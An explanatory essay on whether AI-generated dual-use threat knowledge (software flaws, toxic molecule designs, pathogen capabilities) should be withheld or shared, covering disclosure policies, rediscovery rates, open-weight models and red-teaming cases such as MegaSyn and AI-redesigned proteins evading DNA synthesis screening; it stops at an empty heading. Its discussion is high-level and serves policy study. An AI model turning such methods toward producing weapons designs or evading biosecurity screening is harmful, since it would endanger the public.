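# Whether dual-use threat knowledge generated by AI should be withheld or shared, and who decides

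## What AI-generated threat knowledge is

Threat knowledge is information about a way to cause harm, such as how to exploit a software flaw, make a toxic molecule, or get around a safeguard, or just the news that one of these things is possible. Much of it comes from people who are trying to prevent harm. Software engineers search their own products for weaknesses, cryptographers try to break the ciphers (methods of scrambling data) that banks and governments rely on, and biologists study what makes a pathogen spread so that they can stop it. A finding that helps a defender close a gap can also help an attacker use it. Each of these professions has its own customs about what to share, when, and with whom.

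AI systems now produce threat knowledge as well. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses them to search open-source software (programs whose code anyone may read and reuse) for security flaws. In the year to 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) logged 37,966 possible flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009 as real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 findings to the maintainers, the people who look after the affected programs, and they had released fixes for 629. There is less evidence from biology. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues listed worrying capabilities that models trained on biological data might have. They noted that scientists had fully realised and validated only one of these examples, with several others in development.

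### Four kinds of threat knowledge

Threat knowledge can be a specific flaw, a design, a general method or a bare fact. These differ in how much work they leave for someone who wants to do harm.

Some threat knowledge concerns one specific flaw. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, wrote a working attack on a flaw in wolfSSL, a library that other programs use to secure their connections. An attacker could have forged the certificates that verify a website's identity and, as Anthropic explained, run a convincing copy of a bank's site. A fix is now available, so this kind of knowledge is very useful to an attacker, but only against people who still run the old version.

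A design is a plan for something that does not yet exist, such as a new molecule that a model proposes. Pannu and colleagues write that researchers have already used computers to explore molecules of increased toxicity. Someone would still have to make such a molecule, and it might not work.

A general method of attack applies to many targets. For example, ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines* outlines how attackers can use AI to work backwards from a published software patch to an attack on the flaw it fixes. No single patch stops this method, because attackers can apply it to each new patch.

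Knowing that something is possible does not tell a person how to do it. If a laboratory announces that its model has found a serious weakness in a common cipher but gives no details, rivals and criminals learn only that the weakness is worth looking for. Anthropic's public ledger reveals even less about flaws that the company has yet to report. It gives only a date and a hash, which is a string of characters computed from the finding. The hash does not reveal the finding, but once the details are published, anyone can use it to check that they match what the company recorded.

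One discovery can contain several of these kinds of knowledge. When Anthropic published the wolfSSL case, it disclosed a flaw that maintainers had already fixed. It also disclosed that an AI model could build a working attack on security code, which remained true after the fix.

### Information hazards, uplift and dual use

Much of the vocabulary for discussing harm from knowledge comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. This definition covers only true information, and a good deal of AI output may be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) describes the company's 37,966 entries as candidates, meaning all the crashes and suspected flaws that Claude produced, counted before any checking. Outside firms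 have reviewed about a sixth of them and confirmed 94.2% of those, but Anthropic has the most serious reports reviewed first, so the rate may not hold for the rest.

Bostrom sorted information hazards partly by the form in which the information travels. He listed six forms, of which three matter most for threat knowledge. (The others concern bad role models, what a message signals about its sender, and vivid wording.)

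A data hazard is a risk that comes from specific content. Nick Bostrom's examples are the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen and the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. Specific flaws and finished designs also fall into this category.

An idea hazard is a risk that comes from a general idea alone, because a capable developer can work out the details. General methods and bare facts often create idea hazards. For example, Bostrom observed that merely demonstrating that a nuclear bomb is possible raises the chance that someone else will try to build one and succeed.

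An attention hazard arises when someone points to a danger, even one already in the open literature. An adversary has many possible ways to do harm and must search for the few that would work best. Publishing a careful ranking of a country's worst vulnerabilities does that search for them. So the fact that information is already public does not settle whether repeating it is safe. A model that ranked thousands of published flaws by potential damage could create an attention hazard without adding any new facts.

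Bostrom thought that in many cases the best response to an information hazard is to do nothing, since ignorance has its own dangers and these are often greater. Clumsy suppression can also draw attention to the information, as the British government found when its attempt to ban the memoir *Spycatcher* in the 1980s helped make the book a bestseller. In his paper, Bostrom lists the ways knowledge can hurt and leaves others to weigh those harms against its benefits.

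Any such weighing needs a measure of uplift, the increase in an attacker's ability over what they could do without the information or tool. Researchers can estimate uplift by setting people a task and giving only some of them access to an AI model. The result depends on the baseline, so Pannu and colleagues stress the comparison with existing tools such as internet search engines. The same answer may greatly increase what a novice can do but add nothing to an expert's ability. Uplift also shrinks as other sources of the same information appear. Defenders gain from information as well, and researchers call the comparison between their gain and the attackers' the offence-defence balance.

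In its loosest sense, "dual-use" describes anything that people can use for good or harm, such as a kitchen knife. Biologists and their regulators use a narrower category, dual-use research of concern, which covers research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health and safety on a broad scale. Pannu and colleagues narrow the focus further, to abilities that could help start a pandemic, which they want evaluators of AI models to look at first. They prefer to define the concern by what a model enables rather than by a list of named pathogens. A list is clear and easy to follow, but it omits new threats, and those are what an AI system is most likely to supply.

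### Whether to look, whom to tell, and who chooses

Arguments about threat knowledge often conflate three decisions that different people can make at different times: whether to look for it, whom to tell about the findings, and who has the authority to make the other two decisions.

Bostrom pointed out that a person worried about an information hazard can invest less in discovering that sort of information instead of censoring it. A laboratory that decides not to search can still do so later, but it cannot unlearn what it finds. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the wartime project to build the atomic bomb, said afterwards that physicists had known sin and that "this is a knowledge which they cannot lose". However, if defenders choose not to look for a flaw in a system, it remains in place for anyone else to find.

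A finder has many options between silence and publication, such as telling only the person able to fix the problem, a vetted group or a regulator, or telling everyone after a delay. The finder can also share different content with different audiences. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) discussed models of how AI might cause harm, and favoured sharing the general insights broadly while keeping detailed scenarios and parameters for trusted technical bodies.

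Rules can change who decides whether to share a finding without changing the finding itself. Quartz (2026) reported such a change in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for partners who use Mythos in security work. The company first required partners to keep findings inside the programme, then let each partner share them at its own discretion, subject to responsible-disclosure standards. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, reported that OpenAI's plan for AI-found flaws lets maintainers decide who learns of them first. Governments also claim a say. The United States has a process for deciding whether to keep a flaw for its own offensive operations, and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the volume of AI-found flaws demands changes to it. For AI safety research, Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, proposes a four-level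 ladder of disclosure and a separate procedure for ruling on information hazards.

It matters who decides because every candidate has an interest in the outcome. Bostrom cited the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who argued that access to secrets is the main source of power for many insiders, which gives them a personal reason to see danger in publication. Scholars lean the other way and tend to think their own field deserves promotion, so Bostrom raised the possibility of bringing outsiders into the decision. Companies have to consider their legal exposure. Some of the workshop's participants suggested safe harbours, which are legal protections for those who report a risk, because firms without them may have strong reasons to suppress what they know.

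### What changes when the finder is an AI system

The customs for handling threat knowledge grew up when findings were fairly scarce and each had a human author. AI disturbs both conditions.

Volume is the easiest change to see. The security company VulnCheck counted 100,000 newly discovered software vulnerabilities in 2026 by November, more than double the total for 2025, according to ITPro. That count includes flaws from every source, so it does not show how many AI found. In Anthropic's own pipeline, outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, of which 1,862 had reached maintainers by that route. Anthropic attributes the backlog to limited capacity. As a result, people hold back real threat knowledge without anyone having decided that they should. Several maintainers have also asked Anthropic to slow down, The Decoder reported.

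Speed and the spread of similar models together shorten the time a secret is worth keeping. Secrecy about a flaw is useful only while nobody else is likely to discover it independently, which security researchers call rediscovery. Software companies long had about 90 days to prepare a repair before the finder published. Anthropic cut that period to 30 days for serious flaws in *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), reasoning that other models will increasingly find what one model can. Google pays researchers for reporting bugs, and its *Expanding Transparency* puts duplicate reports at 15 times the 2023 number, which is consistent with this reasoning. The figure is only suggestive, since duplicates would also rise if people sent in more reports of every sort, and the count covers people who report flaws, not people who exploit them.

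As discovery becomes cheaper and easier, more people can do it. Anthropic describes discovery as vastly more straightforward with Mythos Preview, and Pannu and colleagues expect AI to make some biological research faster and cheaper and to make complex tools usable by less experienced people. Expense and training used to informally limit who could find a serious flaw or design a new molecule, and the few who could had usually spent years in a profession and absorbed its rules.

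The least familiar change is that there may be no single human finder. A researcher who discovers something dangerous has a conscience, a reputation and usually an employer, which together often determine what happens next. An AI-generated finding may pass through the company that built the model, the customer who ran it, an outside firm that checked the result and the maintainer who received the report, each with a partial claim to decide. Anthropic says that, under its policy, a human researcher has generally reviewed and confirmed each finding it reports. Its new deadlines do not cover AI findings that no human has reviewed, such as those from its own OSS Scanner, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*. Anthropic's policy also does not bind someone who runs a comparable model alone.

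### Why software, encryption and biology differ

The same finding can call for different treatment in different fields, depending partly on whether a fix exists, how fast the fix reaches the people who need it, and whether anyone can undo the harm if it comes too late.

Software flaws can usually be fixed, and the fix can be sent over the same networks as the program. Anthropic counts 629 fixes that maintainers have released, but warns that users may not have installed them. Hospitals, power companies and others with equipment that is hard to update can lag well behind. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where to look. Once a user installs it, attackers can no longer use the flaw against that user, though this does not undo any earlier theft of data. Telling maintainers about a flaw early therefore helps them protect users.

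Many encryption weaknesses are mistakes in the programs that carry it out, like the one in wolfSSL, and maintainers fix them as they would any other bug. A weakness in the cipher or the published standard is harder to fix, because both ends of a connection have to use the same method and everyone must therefore move to a new one more or less together. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic's revised policy is to agree a timetable with vendors, instead of applying its usual deadline, when a fix requires changing a technical specification. A new standard does little to protect messages sent before the change, because anyone who recorded them in encrypted form can still read them if the old method is broken.

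Biology has no equivalent of the software update. A new pathogen may have no vaccine or treatment, and any that scientists develop must be tested, manufactured and given to people one at a time while the disease spreads by itself. Pannu and colleagues draw the line at transmissibility, because toxins and non-transmissible pathogens can injure large groups but the damage limits itself, whereas a pandemic's does not. One partial exception is DNA synthesis screening, which companies that make DNA to order use to catch dangerous requests. In the Paraphrase Project, Microsoft researchers showed that AI-redesigned proteins could slip past this screening, and the makers of the screening software could then improve it much as they would fix any other program.

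One difference from software favors openness in biology. An attacker can exploit a software flaw with just a computer, but using a biological design to cause harm still takes materials, equipment and laboratory skill. Pannu and colleagues expect this gap to narrow as AI models connect to automated laboratories, which reduce the time and expertise needed. They also warn that restricting scientific information, especially in biology, faces serious practical and legal obstacles, and they advise governments to focus on the few capabilities that could lead to a pandemic.

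## When sharing helps defenders more than attackers

A disclosure that protects people in one field can endanger them in another, partly because a fix may exist in only one of them. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out the other reasons in discussing whether researchers should publish AI work that people could misuse. Its framework is based on the knowledge and the people who might receive it, so it applies equally to findings from an AI system. The framework covers only security. Shevlane and Dafoe leave the benefits of openness for science and the economy to be weighed separately, so a publication with a poor security balance may still be worthwhile.

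### What each side gains

Publication does not help an attacker who would have obtained the knowledge anyway, a situation Shevlane and Dafoe call counterfactual possession. Some attackers have the expertise and money to make the discovery themselves. Others can learn it from fellow attackers, so one capable group's discovery may soon spread to many more.

Researchers often argue that publishing does no harm because another group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe want them to ignore this argument and ask "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" If every group expects a rival to publish soon, every group publishes. Their advice suits a field that can agree on common rules, but a maintainer who knows that someone else will publish a flaw on Friday still has to prepare for it.

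Publishing threat knowledge helps an attacker who lacks it only if they can understand and use it. That depends on whether they follow the research and how much work they would still have to do after reading it. Defensive knowledge sometimes helps attackers too, since the design of a detection system can show them how to avoid it.

Publishing a finding most helps people who are skilled enough to use it but could not have produced it themselves, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call the "Goldilocks zone". Ready-made exploit code extends the zone down to near-novices, while an insight that only a handful of scientists could have had extends it up to very able attackers. Capable AI models should shift the whole zone down, because they help less skilled people apply a finding and let moderately skilled people produce it without the publication.

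What defenders would have known anyway matters too. A warning helps most when a system has many hidden weaknesses and defenders could not have guessed which one to worry about, and it helps little when there is one obvious way to misuse the technology. Its value also depends on how many more people start working on a remedy because of it.

Defenders' effort helps only if a remedy exists. Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a superficial change would remove the weakness or whether it is fundamental to the system. If defenders cannot fix the weakness, they may still be able to detect the attack and so stop or deter it. A remedy must then reach the people who need it. The owner of a website can protect every visitor by changing the code in one place, but fixing a flaw in a physical product may require thousands of owners to act.

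Whoever discovers a threat can compare the benefits to defenders and attackers for each form of disclosure, since each reaches different people. A description of the problem without working code is harder for low-skilled attackers to use, though it may prompt others to write the code. Researchers can also favor defenders by preparing defensive tools first and publishing them more freely than their other findings.

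### Why the habits of software security travel badly

Shevlane and Dafoe developed the framework partly in response to an argument over OpenAI's text generator, GPT-2. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it held back the larger versions, fearing that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Critics also drew on that field. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, defended the immediate release of his own team's model by comparing it with information security research, where defenders need access to dangerous tools. Two master's students at Brown University rebuilt GPT-2 to show that partial release was futile, and one of them pointed out that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing.

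The arguments for sharing work in software because vendors can often write a complete fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Software flaws are also plentiful and usually easier to find than new scientific results, so attackers may well find them without help.

Physical locks are different because owners may have to replace them by hand, one at a time. In 2003 Matt Blaze, a computer security researcher, published details of a weakness in the master-key systems that hotels and offices use. He acknowledged that the only complete remedy was to replace the system with one that had no master key, and locksmiths accused him of irresponsibility.

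In other fields there may be no remedy. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that some viruses, such as HIV, have resisted every attempt at a vaccine, which removes much of the defensive value of publishing how to make a pathogen. Research on uranium enrichment is a more extreme case, because learning how to build a centrifuge doesn't help a country build better bunkers.

Shevlane and Dafoe worried most about misuse of AI that exploits ordinary social habits. In 2019, for example, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People recognise each other by voice, a habit that cannot be patched like software and that nobody would want to remove. Detection offers only partial protection. The team behind Grover, a model that generates fake news articles, used their own detector to filter its output. The articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector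 could train on many such articles.

They conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing does in computer security. They call the analysis preliminary and support it with reasons, not measurements. The contrast with software has also weakened since 2020. Maintainers have released fixes for only a small share of the AI-found flaws that Anthropic has reported to them, so someone who finds a flaw can no longer assume that a patch will follow within weeks. A flaw in old hospital equipment, or in a program with one volunteer maintainer, may be more like the master-key problem than like a flaw in a web browser.

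### A worked example

A small calculation shows how these factors interact. The model below is this text's own illustration, and its numbers are assumptions.

Suppose a finder keeps a flaw secret for M months, and attackers find it independently at a constant rate of λ a month. The probability that they have found it by month t is 1 − e^(−λt). Users are at risk from the moment attackers find the flaw until the period ends. Adding up that probability over the whole period gives the expected exposed time:

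M − (1 − e^(−λM))/λ

If knowledge is kept secret for 24 months and λ is 0.01 per month (about an 11% chance of discovery within a year), the expected exposure is 2.7 months. If λ is 0.15 (about an 83% chance), the expected exposure is 17.5 months.

Now suppose the finder privately tells the vendor. More people know, so λ now includes a leak rate of 0.02 a month. The vendor releases a fix after 4 months, and for simplicity every user installs it that day, so M is now 4. The expected exposure falls to 0.2 months at the lower rate and 1.1 months at the higher one. If the finder publishes immediately instead, attackers know from the first day and everyone is exposed for the full 4 months.

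| Choice | Exposed months at λ = 0.01 | Exposed months at λ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Silence for 24 months | 2.7 | 17.5 |
| Private disclosure, fix after 4 months | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Immediate publication, fix after 4 months | 4 | 4 |
| Private disclosure, no fix in 24 months | 6.9 | 18.2 |
| Immediate publication, no fix in 24 months | 24 | 24 |

Without a fix, private disclosure is worse than silence. When attackers are unlikely to find the flaw on their own (λ = 0.01), private disclosure leaves users exposed for 6.9 months, compared with 2.7 under silence, because the flaw could leak at any time during the two years and users gain no protection. When attackers would probably find the flaw early anyway (λ = 0.15), the two options are almost the same. At the lower rate, private disclosure beats silence if a fix arrives within about 14 months.

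Exposure in this model means only that attackers have the knowledge, but how much harm follows depends on several things the model leaves out. It omits severity, so a flaw that crashes a game counts the same as one that lets attackers into a bank's systems. It also omits attacker skill and therefore has no Goldilocks zone. It leaves out deterrence, although a government might refrain from using a weakness for fear of retaliation. In the rows without a fix, defenders gain nothing from a warning, but in practice they might switch off the affected feature or watch for attacks.

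### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Attackers rarely announce their discoveries, so λ is hard to measure. Two 2017 studies tried to estimate it with different methods, but their data come from before AI systems found flaws in large numbers.

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, used data on a private collection of more than 200 zero-day exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) from 2002 to 2016. It estimated how much of such a stockpile outsiders would find and disclose, which depended on how long the owner waited before checking. The median was 0.87% over 90 days and 5.76% over a year, and the figure for the full 14 years was 40%. The exploits lasted 6.9 years on average. If the chance of discovery were constant, the one-year figure would correspond to a λ of about 0.005 a month and the average life to about 0.012, so 0.01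 is a reasonable value for that period.

Ablon and Bogart saw an argument for stockpiling in these numbers. Rediscovery may be rare because flaws are very hard to find, or because there are so many that two searchers seldom find the same one. If there are many, fixing one protects users only modestly, since an attacker can look for another. They also gave the opposing argument, that any chance of an adversary finding the same flaw may be too high if the consequences are severe.

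Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* questioned how far the RAND study could settle the matter, because its dataset was small and possibly unusual. RAND had also measured how often flaws become public, whereas critics of government secrecy worry about how often foreign intelligence services find them and keep them secret.

Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used more than 2,600 records from the makers of widely used software and counted a rediscovery when two different parties reported the same flaw. The overall rediscovery rate was 12.7%, ranging from 10.8% for Chrome to 21.9% for Android. These figures come from a corrected edition, because the original had counted some Chrome duplicates that came from Google's own automated testing or from one person reporting twice.

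The 12.7% is a share of the whole dataset, and the records cover different periods for different products, so it can't be converted into a monthly rate. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. Herr and his co-authors also cite Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL that went unnoticed for three years before two teams found it within days of each other. Rediscoveries seem to cluster in time, which a constant λ does not capture. The clustering may arise because researchers adopt the same tools and turn to the same code at about the same time.

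AI appears to have made the clustering much stronger. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system on most servers), reported in April that different groups were sending in the same issue within a few days, before a fix was ready (greg k-h, 2026). According to the project's new documentation, bugs found with AI surface across several researchers "often on the same day" (quoted in Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Linus Torvalds, who leads the project, called AI-detected bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing list almost entirely unmanageable*). Outside Linux, in October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, according to the survey *SoK* (2026).

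These observations concern people who report flaws to maintainers, many of whom run similar models on the same code. Maintainers can see duplicate reports, but they cannot tell which of the other flaws attackers have also found. Criminals can also use the same tools. If attackers found a flaw in ten days on average (λ = 3 a month), private disclosure with a 4-month fix would leave 3.7 months of exposure in the model above, against 4 for immediate publication. Secrecy would then give almost no protection, and only a faster fix would help.

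### How many flaws attackers use, and how soon

Most flaws never lead to an attack. Michael Daniel, a former White House cybersecurity coordinator, said in an interview for AFP's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026) that attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6% of flaws and that he saw no sign of an increase. Public exploit code is also uncommon. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (2026) covered 332,590 entries in the CVE list, the public register of known flaws, and found exploit code on the code-sharing site GitHub for 8,453 of them, about 2.5%. The two percentages measure different things, because some published code never leads to an attack and some attackers keep their code private.

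If defenders could identify the few dangerous flaws, they could withhold those and publish the rest without much worry. But prediction is poor for the flaws that attackers exploit fastest. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a study of the European Union's vulnerability database, found that 42% of the flaws exploited within a day had scored below 10% on a widely used prediction system. Severity ratings did not help either, because attackers now exploit flaws of every severity at about the same speed.

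Attackers now exploit flaws much faster. In the European data, the median time to exploitation was about 550 days for flaws published in 2019–2021 and between 3 and 11 days for those published in 2024–2026. On GitHub, the median gap between a flaw's publication and the first exploit code was 6 days in 2023 and 2024, and 1 day in 2025. Daniel told AFP that criminals used to wait a month or two for a demonstration of an attack and another month or two for a ready-made kit, and that both steps now take hours or days.

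Some of the apparent collapse comes from the way researchers count. A flaw from 2026 that attackers first use in 2028 is not yet in the data, so recent years include only the quick cases. A few slow cases can also distort an average. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) cites an earlier study by Householder and colleagues in which the median time to published exploit code was 2 days but the mean was 91. It also cites Charrier and Weiner, who found that attackers had used 97 of 138 exploited flaws disclosed in 2023 as zero-days, and that the average time to exploitation was 5 days. Correcting for these effects would change the size of the fall, but several datasets and Daniel's experience indicate that attackers now need days rather than months.

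Publication can also change the scale of attacks. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* also summarises a study by Bilge and Dumitras, who searched records from 11 million computers and identified 18 flaws that attackers had used before disclosure. Those hidden attacks lasted 312 days on average. After disclosure, the volume of attacks rose by a factor of up to 100,000. Eighteen cases are a small sample, but the increase suggests that the model in the previous part is too favourable to immediate publication, because it counts a month in which one spy agency holds a flaw the same as a month in which every criminal does.

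### Whether others can repeat a restricted finding

Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview, and the value of that restriction depends on what outsiders can find with the models they already have. Several groups have tried to reproduce its published findings. The security company Vidoc concluded in *We reproduced Anthropic's Mythos findings with public models* that public models already had the relevant abilities and that defenders should prepare for that instead of relying on restriction. AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding security flaws, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight models it tested detected the best-known flaw Mythos had found, including a small model that cost 11 cents per million tokens (a token is a fragment of text).

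A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum objected in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* that AISLE had told the models which parts of the code to examine and hinted at what to look for. *Needles and haystacks*, by Semgrep, another security company, shows that selecting the code for the models makes a large difference. Semgrep tested public models on a flaw that Mythos had found in the operating system OpenBSD. When the models received the whole file, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro missed the flaw in all eight attempts. When they received only the relevant function, Opus 4.6 identified it as faulty in seven of eight attempts, and OpenAI's GPT 5.4 did so in all eight.

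An academic study also had discouraging results for would-be imitators. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws linked to Mythos, without describing the flaws. The models found the intended flaw in 6 of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 succeeded five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once, and Kimi K2, whose weights anyone can download, never. All six successes involved the same two flaws. However, the paper's methods section gives an identifier from May 2025 for the model its results call Opus 4.7, so the Claude figure may describe a much older system.

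Cheaper models did better when they could try repeatedly. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested ten inexpensive models on 95 flaws that AISLE's own system had discovered, again supplying the relevant files. The best model found 65 of them over four attempts, and the ten models together found 85, far more than any single run. Most of the flaws that every model missed were in programs written in C, the language of much of the world's basic infrastructure. The researchers work for AISLE, and the benchmark includes only flaws that AI had already found.

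All these tests except Vidoc's clearly gave the models the location of the flaw, which attackers must normally find for themselves. They are therefore better evidence about what happens after a partial disclosure than about finding flaws from scratch. A company that announces its model has found a serious flaw in a particular component gives outsiders much of the help that the researchers gave their models. A flaw will probably stay secret longer if outsiders don't know where to look.

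How much longer depends on how quickly public models improve. Anyone can download open-weight models and run them without the developer's safeguards. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimated that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on 70 short tasks, but only matched one from November 2025 on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had far fewer simulated networks than short tasks, and because a model that stalls partway through an attack may lack either hacking skill or the ability to follow a long plan.

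AISI describes this gap as time for defenders to prepare. If open models trail by six months, a company that restricts a new capability can expect about six months before people outside its control have something similar. However, the open models matched only closed models released before the large jump that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump. The gap may have widened again since then. In a later joint test by AISI and its American counterpart, Kimi K3, the strongest open-weight model on these tasks, still trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

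To include this effect in the worked example, suppose λ, the rate at which attackers find the secret, is 0.01 a month for six months, until open models catch up, and 0.15 a month afterwards. Two years of silence then lead to 12.3 exposed months instead of 2.7. Private disclosure with a 4-month fix still leads to only 0.2 exposed months, because the fix arrives before open models catch up. AISI measured only cyber skills and cautions against extending the result to other abilities, so its estimate can't be used to predict how long a restricted biological finding would stay out of reach.

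## Whether to run exercises that search for new attacks

Before deciding whether to share a finding or keep it secret, people must decide whether to look for one. Companies, governments and scientists look in several ways, and they call most of them red-teaming, a military planning term for an authorised attempt to defeat a defence or bring out a danger in order to learn about it. The term covers exercises with very different risks. Some leave nothing dangerous behind, while others could leave a new weapon design on somebody's computer.

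### What people mean by red-teaming

Capability tests measure what an AI model can do. *Prioritizing High-Consequence Biological Capabilities in Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2024) lists the usual methods: automated questions, sessions in which people or other AI models try to draw out harmful abilities, and trials that give only some people access to the model. In two small studies from that time, people playing would-be attackers did not plan significantly better with a leading chatbot than with a search engine. Those chatbots date from 2023, so the results are weak evidence about today's. Capability tests are still used, and their main safety advantage is that they usually concern known dangers. The testers already have the answers and want to learn how much of that information the model can supply.

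Other exercises attack a particular defence so that its owner can repair it. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Khan and Thorat, 2026) calls for many more of these against DNA synthesis screening. The Paraphrase Project was one, and it ended with a repair. Kevin Esvelt, a biosecurity researcher at MIT, led another. With the FBI's knowledge, his team placed disguised orders for DNA from a toxin gene and from the 1918 pandemic influenza virus, and most of the suppliers sent it. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of suppliers, replied that the system had worked as intended, so the two sides disagreed about whether the exercise had found a fault.

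In an open-ended search, people ask what harm is possible rather than testing a particular model or defence. They may find a threat that nobody has thought of, and there may be nobody who can fix it.

In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented crisis and decide what they would do, which requires no laboratory and usually no new technical content. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe* (Severance, O'Prey and colleagues, 2025) describes one that the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, ran with the Munich Security Conference in February 2025. Fourteen senior figures from government, industry and research followed a fictional pandemic through three stages covering thirteen months. An extremist group posing as a biotechnology start-up had used AI design tools to engineer the virus, which infected more than 850 million people and killed 60 million.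 In the last stage, the participants acted as an international commission of inquiry and judged possible controls by how well they would work, how feasible they were and how much they would hold back useful science.

None of the fourteen favoured waiting to see what happened, and they thought bodies such as the World Health Organization lacked the technical expertise to handle such a threat. They also called the scenario plausible, but that judgement deserves less weight because the organisers wrote the scenario and chose its assessors. A tabletop exercise is better at showing where institutions would fail than how likely an attack is.

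The script of an exercise can also reveal dangerous information. The published Munich scenario names a type of virus and the kinds of software that the fictional attackers used. These details were general and public, but the discussion of controls hardly depended on them. In *Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions*, a guide for newcomers to the field, Bakerlee and Alexanian (2024) suggest the simpler approach of using an imaginary virus that the organisers define only by traits such as how deadly and contagious it is, with no underlying biology.

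### Forty thousand molecules in six hours

Open-ended search with AI came to public attention through Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that looks for drugs against rare and infectious diseases. In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse AI made for drug discovery, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. The company's scientists had never considered the question. They had spent decades using computers to improve human health, partly by predicting which molecules are toxic so as to avoid them.

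Fabio Urbina, a senior scientist, and Sean Ekins, his company's chief executive, ran an experiment with their software, MegaSyn. It proposes new molecules and normally marks down those likely to be poisonous, but they set it to favour them instead. In under six hours it produced about 40,000 candidates that met the score they had set. Some were known chemical weapons that were not in its training data, and many were unfamiliar molecules that the software rated as more toxic than an established nerve agent.

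Urbina and Ekins became uneasy and stopped without narrowing down the list or testing anything. In a 2022 commentary with two co-authors, they withheld the details of their approach, although the journal's reviewers could see them. They also briefed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Paul Root Wolpe, a bioethicist at Emory University, told Scientific American that their instinct was right and that, once they felt they could demonstrate a potential threat, they were obliged not to push it further.

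The experiment's 40,000 molecules were only predicted to be toxic. Nobody checked whether a chemist could make the new ones or whether they would work as weapons. The predictions were also somewhat uncertain, because the toxicity model was trained mostly on pesticides, pollutants and drugs, and the new molecules were very different from those. However, the software generated real chemical weapons that were not in its training data, so at least some of the list was sound. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, objected that what seems possible in theory has often failed in practice. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that producing so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the making of a weapon.

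### Two older disputes

Virologists had similar arguments before AI. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in influenza research. They wanted to know whether a virus that rarely passes between people could gain the ability to spread among them. An advisory board to the US government first asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out key details, then reversed itself in March 2012 after seeing revised manuscripts. Both papers appeared in full that year. Flu researchers had meanwhile agreed to pause such work, and they resumed it in 2013. The board considered the research only after the viruses existed, so it could advise on little except how much to publish.

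The second dispute was over DEEP VZN, a five-year programme that the US Agency for International Development (USAID) launched in 2021 to collect unknown viruses from wild animals and work out which might infect people. Supporters expected earlier warnings and faster vaccines. Critics, including Esvelt, argued that a public list of the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic would also help anyone able to build a virus from its genetic sequence. USAID ended the programme in 2023.

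Both projects moved slowly enough for outsiders to object, because the ferret experiments needed high-containment laboratories and DEEP VZN needed a budget and the cooperation of other countries. MegaSyn took only one night, so a safeguard that depends on a funder or reviewer noticing the project in time would have missed it.

### Arguments for searching

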